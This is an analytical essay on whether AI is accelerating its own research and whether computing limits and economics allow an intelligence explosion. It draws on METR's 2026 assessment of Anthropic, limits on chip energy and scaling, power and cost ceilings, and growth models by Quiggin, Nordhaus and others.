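The most important evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, along with figures on staff and the computing used for training.

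They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

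Earlier estimates were lower. In September, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives the report's estimate as at least 1.5 times, and the report on Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put the figure at 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has kept for internal use. As thezvi notes, one could still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

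METR is confident that the computing power the company used for training had not started to grow faster, so this cannot explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. People still did most of the research, with AI assisting them, but METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

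The result is less solid than the headline suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI is strongest. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

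Outsiders cannot check the most important parts. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who defended this by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That may be true, but readers must still rely on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, and that its own team disagreed about some of the findings.

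The least reliable figure in the assessment comes from informal polls, in which Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and the measured pace of progress supports its caution. If researchers were 12 times as productive, one would expect the speed of progress to much more than double, unless something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, was holding them back.

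In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

A doubling of pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without any growth in staff, computing or other outside inputs. All of these were still growing quickly in 2026. In September, two months before METR's assessment, they proposed a test that separates the two cases. The feedback sustains itself if

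r · u · 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch index. The 6.5 comes from past models and implies that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points. For r to be 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model hardly helped researchers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated, so the true figure is probably lower. On this basis, they judge that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself.

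This conclusion depends on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as in the highest estimate above, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent per point, which a gain of 9 per cent would pass. But if staff were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, which is below even this lower threshold.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, despite rapid gains on standard tests. Putting his shortfall into Cunningham and colleagues' formula with r = 1 gives a total gain in research effort of only 1.3 to 1.6 times between the two Claude models. METR's later estimate that AI had raised Anthropic's pace about 1.7 times is slightly higher, but it includes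 models more capable than Opus 4.8. It confirms that AI is speeding up research, but does little to refute Naam.

Both calculations average over the recent past, but the feedback is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were of almost no use to them. If each new point on the index adds more to research than the last, the test could be met soon even though the average since 2025 falls short.

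The recent acceleration could, however, be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training a model involved two processes that used equal amounts of computing, and AI could improve only one of them, progress would be rapid at first. But even if that process came to need no computing at all, overall efficiency would only double, and progress would then slow until AI learned to improve the other process too. They expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, but it is not confident of this, and its view changed several times during the study.

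The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has nevertheless responded by moving its timeline five months earlier and now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). A single year of faster progress at one company is weak evidence for so precise a date. But that progress is a considerable problem for sceptics who expected the rising difficulty of research to cancel out AI's contribution, because this has not yet happened at Anthropic.

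Better estimates will need figures that only the companies have, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and machine researchers, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in late November of how well its models predicted text after their basic training, and urged other companies to do the same. Such records would help show whether AI is improving faster across the industry, but not how much of the improvement comes from machine researchers.

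## Whether computing itself runs into limits

Machine researchers run on chips, and chips need electricity, so an intelligence explosion could stall for lack of computing even if r is well above 1. The limits might come from physical law, chip engineering, the supply of power and money, or the problems that people want computers to solve. The physical limits are decades away, but chip engineers ran into serious trouble twenty years ago, and a shortage of electricity could hold back AI training within a few years.

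### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it destroys information. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why. The logical operation AND turns two bits into one, and a result of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The missing information can't vanish, so it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. For each bit erased, the minimum energy is

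E = k_B · T · ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 K), E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's minimum with a microscopic particle that could rest in either of two hollows, so that its position stored one bit. The more slowly they reset the bit, the closer the heat released came to the minimum.

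Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one operation on 16-bit numbers, or 250 million times the minimum needed to discard a single bit. Each operation discards many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that ratio. If an operation discards about 5,000 bits, roughly one for each transistor in a simple 16-bit multiplier, it uses about 50,000 times the minimum.

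Ordinary chips will not close even that gap. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that a transistor needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's energy to switch reliably, and that charging the wires between transistors takes energy too. They write the cost of one operation as

energy = N·Q + N·C·L·V²

N is the number of transistors that switch, Q the energy per switch, C the electrical capacitance of a metre of wire, L the length of wire per transistor and V the voltage. Nobody knows how low these can go, so Ho and colleagues gave each a wide range (for example, 30 to 3,000 switches and 0.1 to 0.6 volts) and drew random combinations by computer. When every quantity is in the middle of its range, wires and transistors use about the same energy. The central estimate is that conventional chips can become 207 times as efficient as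 the H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000.

The efficiency of graphics chips such as the H100 has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take 21 years, reaching the ceiling around 2043. Efficiency used to improve faster. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives a doubling time of 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009 and calculates that this pace would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years.

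Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses none, because its output determines its input. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do every calculation with reversible steps like this, which would avoid the limit. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving charge without erasing information gave off far less heat than k_B·T·ln 2. But reversible circuits have to move charge gradually, which makes them slow. Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate because chips would need substantial redesign.

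Lloyd also asked what physics would allow if engineering were no obstacle. A one-kilogram computer that could turn its entire mass into useful energy would perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and in a volume of one litre it could store about 10³¹ bits. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If computer speed doubled every two years from there, it would take nearly 240 years to reach Lloyd's bound.

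None of this prevents a singularity in the weak sense. Physical law caps the efficiency of one kind of chip at a level far above today's, and that cap does not determine how many chips people can build.

### Transistors that no longer get much faster

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its switching frequency:

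P ∝ C · V² · f

If engineers divide every dimension of a transistor and its voltage V by s, its capacitance C falls to 1/s of its old value and its switching frequency f can rise by a factor of s. Its power, which is proportional to CV²f, therefore falls to 1/s². Since s² times as many transistors fit on the same area, the chip runs no hotter. With s at 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, and they ran 40 per cent faster.

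Dennard scaling broke down around 2004 because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Below a certain voltage, transistors do not switch off properly and leak current. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, power per transistor no longer falls, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles every generation. According to *Economics after Moore's Law*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, computer performance had grown by more than 50 per cent a year since 1985 and then slowed. Manufacturers held clock speeds down and put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only when programmers can divide up the work.

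The speed of single processors levelled off because of heat, not a failure to automate design, and the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling about every sixteen months. The levelling-off therefore only resembles the one Vinge described as a sign that no singularity is coming.

Shrinking itself has now slowed as well. TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced in April that its A13 process will save 6 per cent of a chip's area compared with A14. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives the expected gains:

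| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Density of logic circuits | Speed, or power saved at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | late 2025 | – | – | – |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.23 times | 10–15 per cent faster, or 25–30 per cent less power |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06 times | no figure |

Together the two steps raise density by 30 per cent in about four years. At that rate density takes more than ten years to double, compared with two under Moore's law. Schilling (2026), in *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, reports that the density of on-chip memory rose even less, by 6 and 11 per cent in the last two steps, though TSMC promises 28 per cent for A14.

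Each step also takes years. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says that developing a process, building the factories and reaching full production now takes five to seven years, with no shortcuts (TrendForce, 2026). Machine researchers might shorten the development, but the factories would still have to be built. Moore's law already depended on a growing number of researchers, and the r of about 5 for chips comes from 1971 to 2014, a period that includes all the years of fast progress. The r could be much lower now.

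Since transistors improve so little, designers have looked for gains elsewhere, including from specialised chips and lower precision. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy selecting and scheduling instructions, whereas a graphics chip applies one instruction to many arithmetic units at once. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100, a graphics chip, still has about ten times as many transistors per operation as the arithmetic needs. The resources needed for multiplication grow roughly with the square of the number of digits, so going from 16 bits to 4 reduces them by a factor of about 16. These gains are large but limited, because they end once a chip uses one-bit numbers and has no overhead left to remove.

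The other route is to package several chips together. The largest chip a manufacturer can print in one piece measures about 860 square millimetres, an area called a reticle. TSMC now produces packages of 5.5 reticles. It plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with about ten large processors and twenty stacks of memory, and a system of 40 reticles on a single wafer for 2029. That is seven times as much silicon in three years. Most of the extra performance comes from the extra silicon, which the buyer has to pay for and power. The real saving comes from moving data over shorter distances. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from separate memory takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it.

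Transistors have already reached the limits of chip engineering, which weakens the versions of the hypothesis that rest on Moore's law, such as Solomonoff's speed explosion. The total amount of computing can still grow as long as someone pays for more chips.

### Whether another kind of computer will take over

Kurzweil's law allows for this, because it predicts a new method of computing whenever an old one reaches its limits. His forecast of three-dimensional circuits was partly right, since manufacturers now stack memory in layers and have begun to stack processors.

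Stacking does not remove the need for a real successor, however, because the layers use the same transistors and give off the same heat. The price of electricity also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years at American industrial prices. If chips cost nothing and reached the 207-fold ceiling, computing would still be only a little over 2,000 times cheaper than it was in 2023, a drop of eleven doublings. At Kurzweil's own recent rate of one doubling every sixteen months, the price would reach that limit in about 2038, seven years before his singularity, so he needs either a new kind of computer by then or much cheaper power.

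Candidates to replace the silicon transistor include reversible circuits, computing with light, analogue chips and quantum computers. Soft Machines wrote in about 2017 that none had a clear path to practical use, and none has replaced the transistor since. Quantum computers exist, but they offer large speed-ups only for certain problems. In earlier transitions, the successor was further along. Engineers built the first transistor in 1947, when vacuum-tube computers were still new, and the integrated circuit appeared in 1959, while separate transistors were still improving quickly.

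The best evidence for Kurzweil's view is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, as he estimates, it is some 350 times as efficient as an H100. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, but the brain at least suggests that matter can compute with less energy than today's chips use. That leaves open whether anyone can manufacture such efficient hardware by the 2030s.

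### Electricity and money

AI companies have been increasing the computing used to train their largest models four- or fivefold a year, mostly by buying more chips rather than waiting for better transistors. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times.

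Growth of this kind uses up any ceiling quickly. If training computation grows fivefold a year and chips improve by a factor h, the power or money that a training run needs must grow by 5/h. The time left before it reaches a ceiling M from a starting level M₀ is

years = ln(M/M₀) / ln(5/h)

To estimate the limit set by power, suppose a training run now draws one gigawatt, about as much as the largest data centre, and that runs do not get longer. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, h, the factor by which it grows each year, is 1.29. To estimate the limit set by money, suppose a run costs $1 billion and computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, which makes h 1.68.

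| Ceiling on one training run | Years of fivefold growth left |
|---|---|
| 10 gigawatts | 1.7 |
| 100 gigawatts (about 3 per cent of the world's electricity) | 3.4 |
| 1,000 gigawatts (more than a quarter) | 5.1 |
| $100 billion | 4.2 |
| $725 billion (the four companies' planned investment for 2026) | 6.0 |
| $120 trillion (roughly the world's yearly output) | 10.7 |

The starting points are rough, but changing them moves the dates only slightly. If a run already costs $3 billion, the dates in the lower half come one year sooner. Doubling the supply of electricity adds six months. Fivefold growth will therefore very probably end by the early 2030s, whatever happens to AI, unless the world economy starts growing at an unprecedented rate.

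This growth may end sooner. The four companies' investment grew by 77 per cent, and with chips improving 1.68-fold, that buys about three times as much new computing as the year before. The supply of AI chips has been growing at a similar rate. Training runs can grow faster than that supply only by using a rising share of all chips, and that share can't exceed 100 per cent. Memory is another constraint. AI processors need stacks of a special fast type, and a package with twenty stacks needs a lot of it. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of this memory.

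Forecasts of an energy crisis in computing, however, have a poor record. In *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, Lahoz-Beltra (2014) argued against Kurzweil that the Internet would consume all the world's electricity by about 2062. He started from an estimate that it used 2 per cent, the output of thirty nuclear power stations, and assumed that stored information doubles every two years. His date does not follow from this assumption, because his results add thirty power stations each year, which is linear growth. If electricity use had doubled every two years along with stored information, the Internet would have taken the whole supply by about 2024. It did not, because engineers kept reducing the energy needed for each bit. The table above allows for such gains, but it would be too pessimistic if they sped up.

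The limit on power supply is close, but computing could still grow a great deal before reaching it and more slowly afterwards. If the limit were 100 gigawatts, training runs would use about 240 times as much computing as today by the time they reached it, and would then grow by perhaps 30 per cent a year as chips improved. The limit would also prevent an intelligence explosion unless software could keep improving on a nearly fixed stock of chips, and the evidence on σ has not settled whether it could.

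### How much more computing buys

Even unlimited computing power would be of limited use if adding more improved results only weakly. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared decades of performance records on five tasks with the computing power used. In each case, a straight line fitted performance against the logarithm of computing power, so improving by a constant amount required multiplying computing power by a constant factor.

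| Task | Gain from ten times as much computing | Share of variation explained, per cent | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88 | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49 | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94 | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87 | 5 |
| BP's success in exploratory offshore drilling | 43 percentage points | 85 | 33 |

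Some of these tasks show why. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. A weather model divides the air into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height takes eight times as much computing. American forecasters' average error for three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. If the error kept falling by 0.33 °F for each tenfold increase in computing, eliminating it would take about a billion times more computing, and the weather is too chaotic for perfect forecasts even then.

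Thompson and colleagues warn that if computing stops getting cheaper, each further step will cost ten times as much as the last and progress in many fields will slow. Thorstad uses their finding against the singularity hypothesis. In *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, Harris reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while computers' intelligence rose far less.

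How poor the returns to computing look depends on the unit, though. On chess's Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger side expects ten times as many points as the weaker. A lead of 242, the gain from ten times as much computing, means four times as many. Ten times as much computing therefore quadruples the odds, and a hundred times as much raises them sixteenfold. Measured in odds, progress in chess has been exponential, and the rating is "linear" only because it is a logarithm of those odds. Drilling success and protein scores stop at 100, so they could never have grown exponentially for long. Of the five tasks, only weather forecasting has a reasonably natural unit, degrees, and there the returns to computing really are poor.

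The figures also overstate how much computing contributed. Programmers were improving their methods during the same decades, and where methods and computing power improved together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues rightly answer that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results, but this doesn't establish how much of the historical gain came from computing alone. They themselves mention a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at world-champion level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so a few years later.

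Logarithmic returns need not stop progress, mainly because algorithms can improve. If the efficiency of AI software triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same chips can do ten times as much work after about two years.

As in chess, exponential growth in computing and software has brought roughly linear gains in AI models as a whole. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. The conversion rate mentioned earlier, 4.5 points for each doubling, predicts nearly the same. Fivefold growth in training computation and a threefold gain in software each year make 3.9 doublings, or about 18 points. If power or money ran short and training computation grew by only 30 per cent a year, the gain would be about 9 points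 a year, so progress would continue at half the pace. The loss would be larger if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the best algorithms help mainly in ever larger training runs.

Progress over the same period looks explosive in METR's measurements. METR times how long skilled people take to do tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, tested a month later. METR considers its tasks too short to give reliable estimates above 16 hours, and in March it corrected an error that had raised recent figures by up to 20 per cent. Even so, the length has doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the longer record.

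So one measure rises in a straight line and the other exponentially, although both describe much the same models. Neither has a natural unit. Nobody can say whether a rise from 150 to 160 points is as large as one from 140 to 150, and a task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard. As in Hutter's chess example, a change of scale could give either curve the shape of the other. This weakens Thorstad's use of Thompson and colleagues as much as any claim of a runaway based on METR's curve. We can tell whether capability is accelerating in a way that matters only if we measure it by something people value for its own sake, such as the pace of research or the output of the economy.

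## Whether cheap computing spreads to the whole economy

The growth economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) that desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Even if computing keeps improving, economic growth will speed up only if computing takes over more of what people buy or more of the work that firms need.

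### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), a blog post that preceded his review of Kurzweil's book, Quiggin asked what a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would do to the economy. Computers might keep doing mostly the same jobs at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would shrink towards zero and the rest of the economy would keep improving at its own slow pace. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had with photography and music, and each activity would then improve as fast as computers do. This had already happened in communications around 1990, when yearly progress rose from 4 or 5 per cent to about 70 per cent.

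Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage rise in the amount people buy when its price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity ε stays constant while the price P falls,

spending on computing ∝ P^(1−ε)

Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, falling 1,024-fold in twenty years, and that computing starts at 5 per cent of total spending, which stays fixed.

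| Elasticity | Computing bought after 20 years | Share of spending after 20 years | Contribution to growth by then, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 256 times as much | 1.25 per cent | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1,024 times as much | 5 per cent | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 4,096 times as much | 20 per cent | 6.9 |

The last column shows computing's share of spending multiplied by the yearly fall in the price of computing, which is about 35 per cent in continuously compounded terms. After another twenty years at an elasticity of 1.2, computing would account for 80 per cent of spending and add 28 percentage points a year to growth, compared with 0.1 points at an elasticity of 0.8.

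Quiggin called this a knife-edge because growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1. But a small departure from 1 changes the economy slowly. At an elasticity of 1.05, computing's share would rise only from 5 to 7 per cent in twenty years, so a stable share over a few decades is not enough to tell which way the economy will eventually go.

He also suspected that the elasticity might be close to 1, because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements need exponentially more computing. He admitted that he had not worked this out, but a simple version of the argument works. If the value of a quantity Q of computing is a·ln Q, where a is a constant, then one more unit is worth a/Q, and buyers keep buying until that equals the price P. Spending, P·Q, therefore always equals a, so the elasticity is 1. Thompson and colleagues found such logarithmic returns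 in several fields. The argument also requires each further step in performance to be worth the same to the buyer, which is doubtful, because the step that makes a driverless car safe enough to sell is worth far more than the ones before it.

In 2005 Quiggin guessed that the elasticity was slightly above 1. When he returned to the question in November under the same title (Quiggin, 2026), he thought it had been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy had hardly changed. He also applied the idea to tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. Tokens are getting much cheaper, so the companies building data centres need demand to grow faster than the price falls. Quiggin considered it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone.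 In that case most of the money invested in data centres would be lost, though he said nobody could be sure.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how industries with little productivity growth can slow a whole economy, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Imagine an economy that produces only computing and haircuts. Output per worker doubles every two years in computing and never changes in barber shops. Barbers' pay has to keep up with pay in computing, or they would change jobs, so haircuts become steadily more expensive relative to computing. If people buy only a little more computing as it gets cheaper, they end up spending most of their money on haircuts, and most of the workforce ends up in barber shops. Growth in the whole economy then falls towards zero, the rate in barber shops. Kumar used similar reasoning to explain why farms, and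 later factories, came to employ a smaller share of workers.

The same thing can happen inside a single firm. If tasks that make up 90 per cent of the work become instantaneous and nothing can replace the rest, output rises at most tenfold, because the remaining tasks are weak links that limit the output of the whole. Even that gain requires the people who did the automated tasks to learn the remaining ones, and if none of them can, output does not rise at all.

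Output can still grow quickly before it reaches a limit. A tenfold rise over fifty years is growth of less than 5 per cent a year, but over ten years it is 26 per cent a year. Weak links therefore prevent unlimited growth while any of them remain, but they allow a burst of growth if machines take over the other tasks quickly.

The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) uses similar arithmetic against forecasts of a boom. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 per cent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 per cent. That assumes customers want twice as much of what these industries sell. If they wanted no more than before, half of the workers would move to other industries and total output would rise by about 10 per cent. The argument's weakness is its assumption that AI will do little for construction,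 hospitality or the care of children and the elderly. People who expect an economic explosion think robots will eventually do much of that work too.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looks for signs of a singularity and separates the effect of cheap computing on what people buy from its effect on how firms produce. If consumers spent nearly all their money on information, the economy would grow as fast as the information industry but no faster. Production has no such limit, because computers can help make more computers.

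His model of production is

Y = F(A·K, L)

Y is output, L is labour, K is information capital such as computers and software, and A is the productivity of that capital, which rises at a constant rate h. Firms invest a fixed share s of output in new capital, and a share δ of existing capital wears out each year. The outcome depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

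If σ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, capital's share of income falls towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing. If σ equals 1, growth is steady. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 per cent, labour hardly matters any more, and the model approaches

Y = A·K

growth rate = h + s·A − δ

Because A rises exponentially, so does the growth rate. Output then follows the same kind of curve as in Kurzweil's law, rising faster than any ordinary exponential but staying finite at every date. In Nordhaus's example, where labour is constant, A rises by 10 per cent a year and σ is 1.25, growth takes off after about 70 years. Wages are growing by 200 per cent a year in year 80, although workers receive a tiny share of total income by then.

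Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 to test how falling prices affect what people buy. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol would have expected, and this shift slowed growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. Information technology was a partial exception, since its overall share rose as its prices fell, but its six categories showed no consistent pattern.

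He then applied six tests to production, using American data up to about 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | σ close to 1 overall, higher for information capital | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
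| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers themselves fell recently | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

Nordhaus counts growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity. In his example, the economy reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate, that would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach 80 per cent of all capital. These dates may well be too late, because he assumes steady trends, which would speed up as a singularity approached. But he could extrapolate only the two tests with positive results, and three of the others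 showed no sign of an approaching singularity.

In the final version of his paper, published in 2021, he still concluded that the singularity was not near. His data end before the arrival of language models, and the enormous investment in data centres since then has probably made the result of the fifth test more positive. More recent evidence on the first test weighs against a singularity. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the economist Young that puts σ between capital and labour at only 0.4 to 0.5.

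However, historical estimates of σ may be a poor guide to AI because they come from periods when machines could not do most human jobs. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. A machine that could do every human task would be a perfect substitute for labour, whatever σ had been before.

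### Models with explosive growth

FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* notes that the main reports on the subject define explosive growth as world economic growth of 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. At 30 per cent, output doubles every two to three years. Jones and Tonetti summarise a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the search for new ideas.

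Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons to expect much faster economic growth from AI that can replace most human labour. The first is that doubling the number of workers and machines would eventually more than double output. They would produce twice as much with existing technology, and some of the extra output would pay for research that improves the technology. Kremer's model has the same feedback, which weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. Spending the extra output on AI workers would restore it. The second reason is that companies could add AI workers much faster than any human population grows. The third is that moving many tasks to machines within a few years would by itself cause a large jump in output.

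Nordhaus's equation illustrates the first two reasons. Suppose machines can do every job, and each one produces goods worth its own cost in a year, so that A is 1. The economy invests 25 per cent of its output in more machines, and 5 per cent of them wear out each year. Even without technological progress, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year (0.25 × 1 − 0.05). Today's economy can't do this because it would soon run out of people to operate the machines. But the result is sensitive to its assumptions. Computer chips go out of date much faster than buildings, and if 20 per cent of the machines needed replacing each year, growth would be only 5 per cent.

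Economic growth could be very fast long before machines can do everything, according to *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, and that growth above 30 per cent requires automating 50 to 70 per cent of them.

These figures are compatible with the idea of weak links, although they seem to conflict with it. Tadepalli's formula for the limit on research capacity also applies to the economy. If machines do 30 per cent of all tasks in unlimited quantity, workers move to the remaining tasks, and σ between tasks is 0.5, output can roughly double. Output then grows by about 19 per cent a year if automating those tasks takes four years, but by less than 2 per cent a year if it takes forty. Partial automation can therefore produce very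 fast growth without any runaway, but only if automation is extremely rapid, and the growth stops when automation stops. *GATE* also includes investment and research, so its results need not match this formula exactly.

Supporters of these models point out that growth has accelerated enormously before. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu adds that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year. Those countries could copy existing technology, so they are not a close precedent, but they do show that an economy can build factories, roads and houses that fast.

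Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) quotes a forecast by Mohammad Bavarian that AI could raise American growth to more than 20 per cent within ten years. Cowen replied that electricity and modern transport had transformed the world in the fifty years after 1870, yet he knew of no extreme growth figures from that period.

### Weak links in the American record

Jones and Tonetti looked for weak links in American growth since 1950. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. They had no direct record of when machines took over each task, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate the timing, a step they call "heroic".

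They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. A firm gains almost nothing when it first automates a task, because it switches at the point where a machine and a worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the task starts to improve at the speed of machines. If automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had kept improving, 87 per cent of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. This helps to explain why a 100-million-fold increase in transistors has had such a modest effect. Better computers add little to growth once they do their existing tasks almost for free, and most growth comes from giving machines new tasks.

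In one set of projections, automation speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, projected income becomes infinite around 2060. Even then, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back total output.

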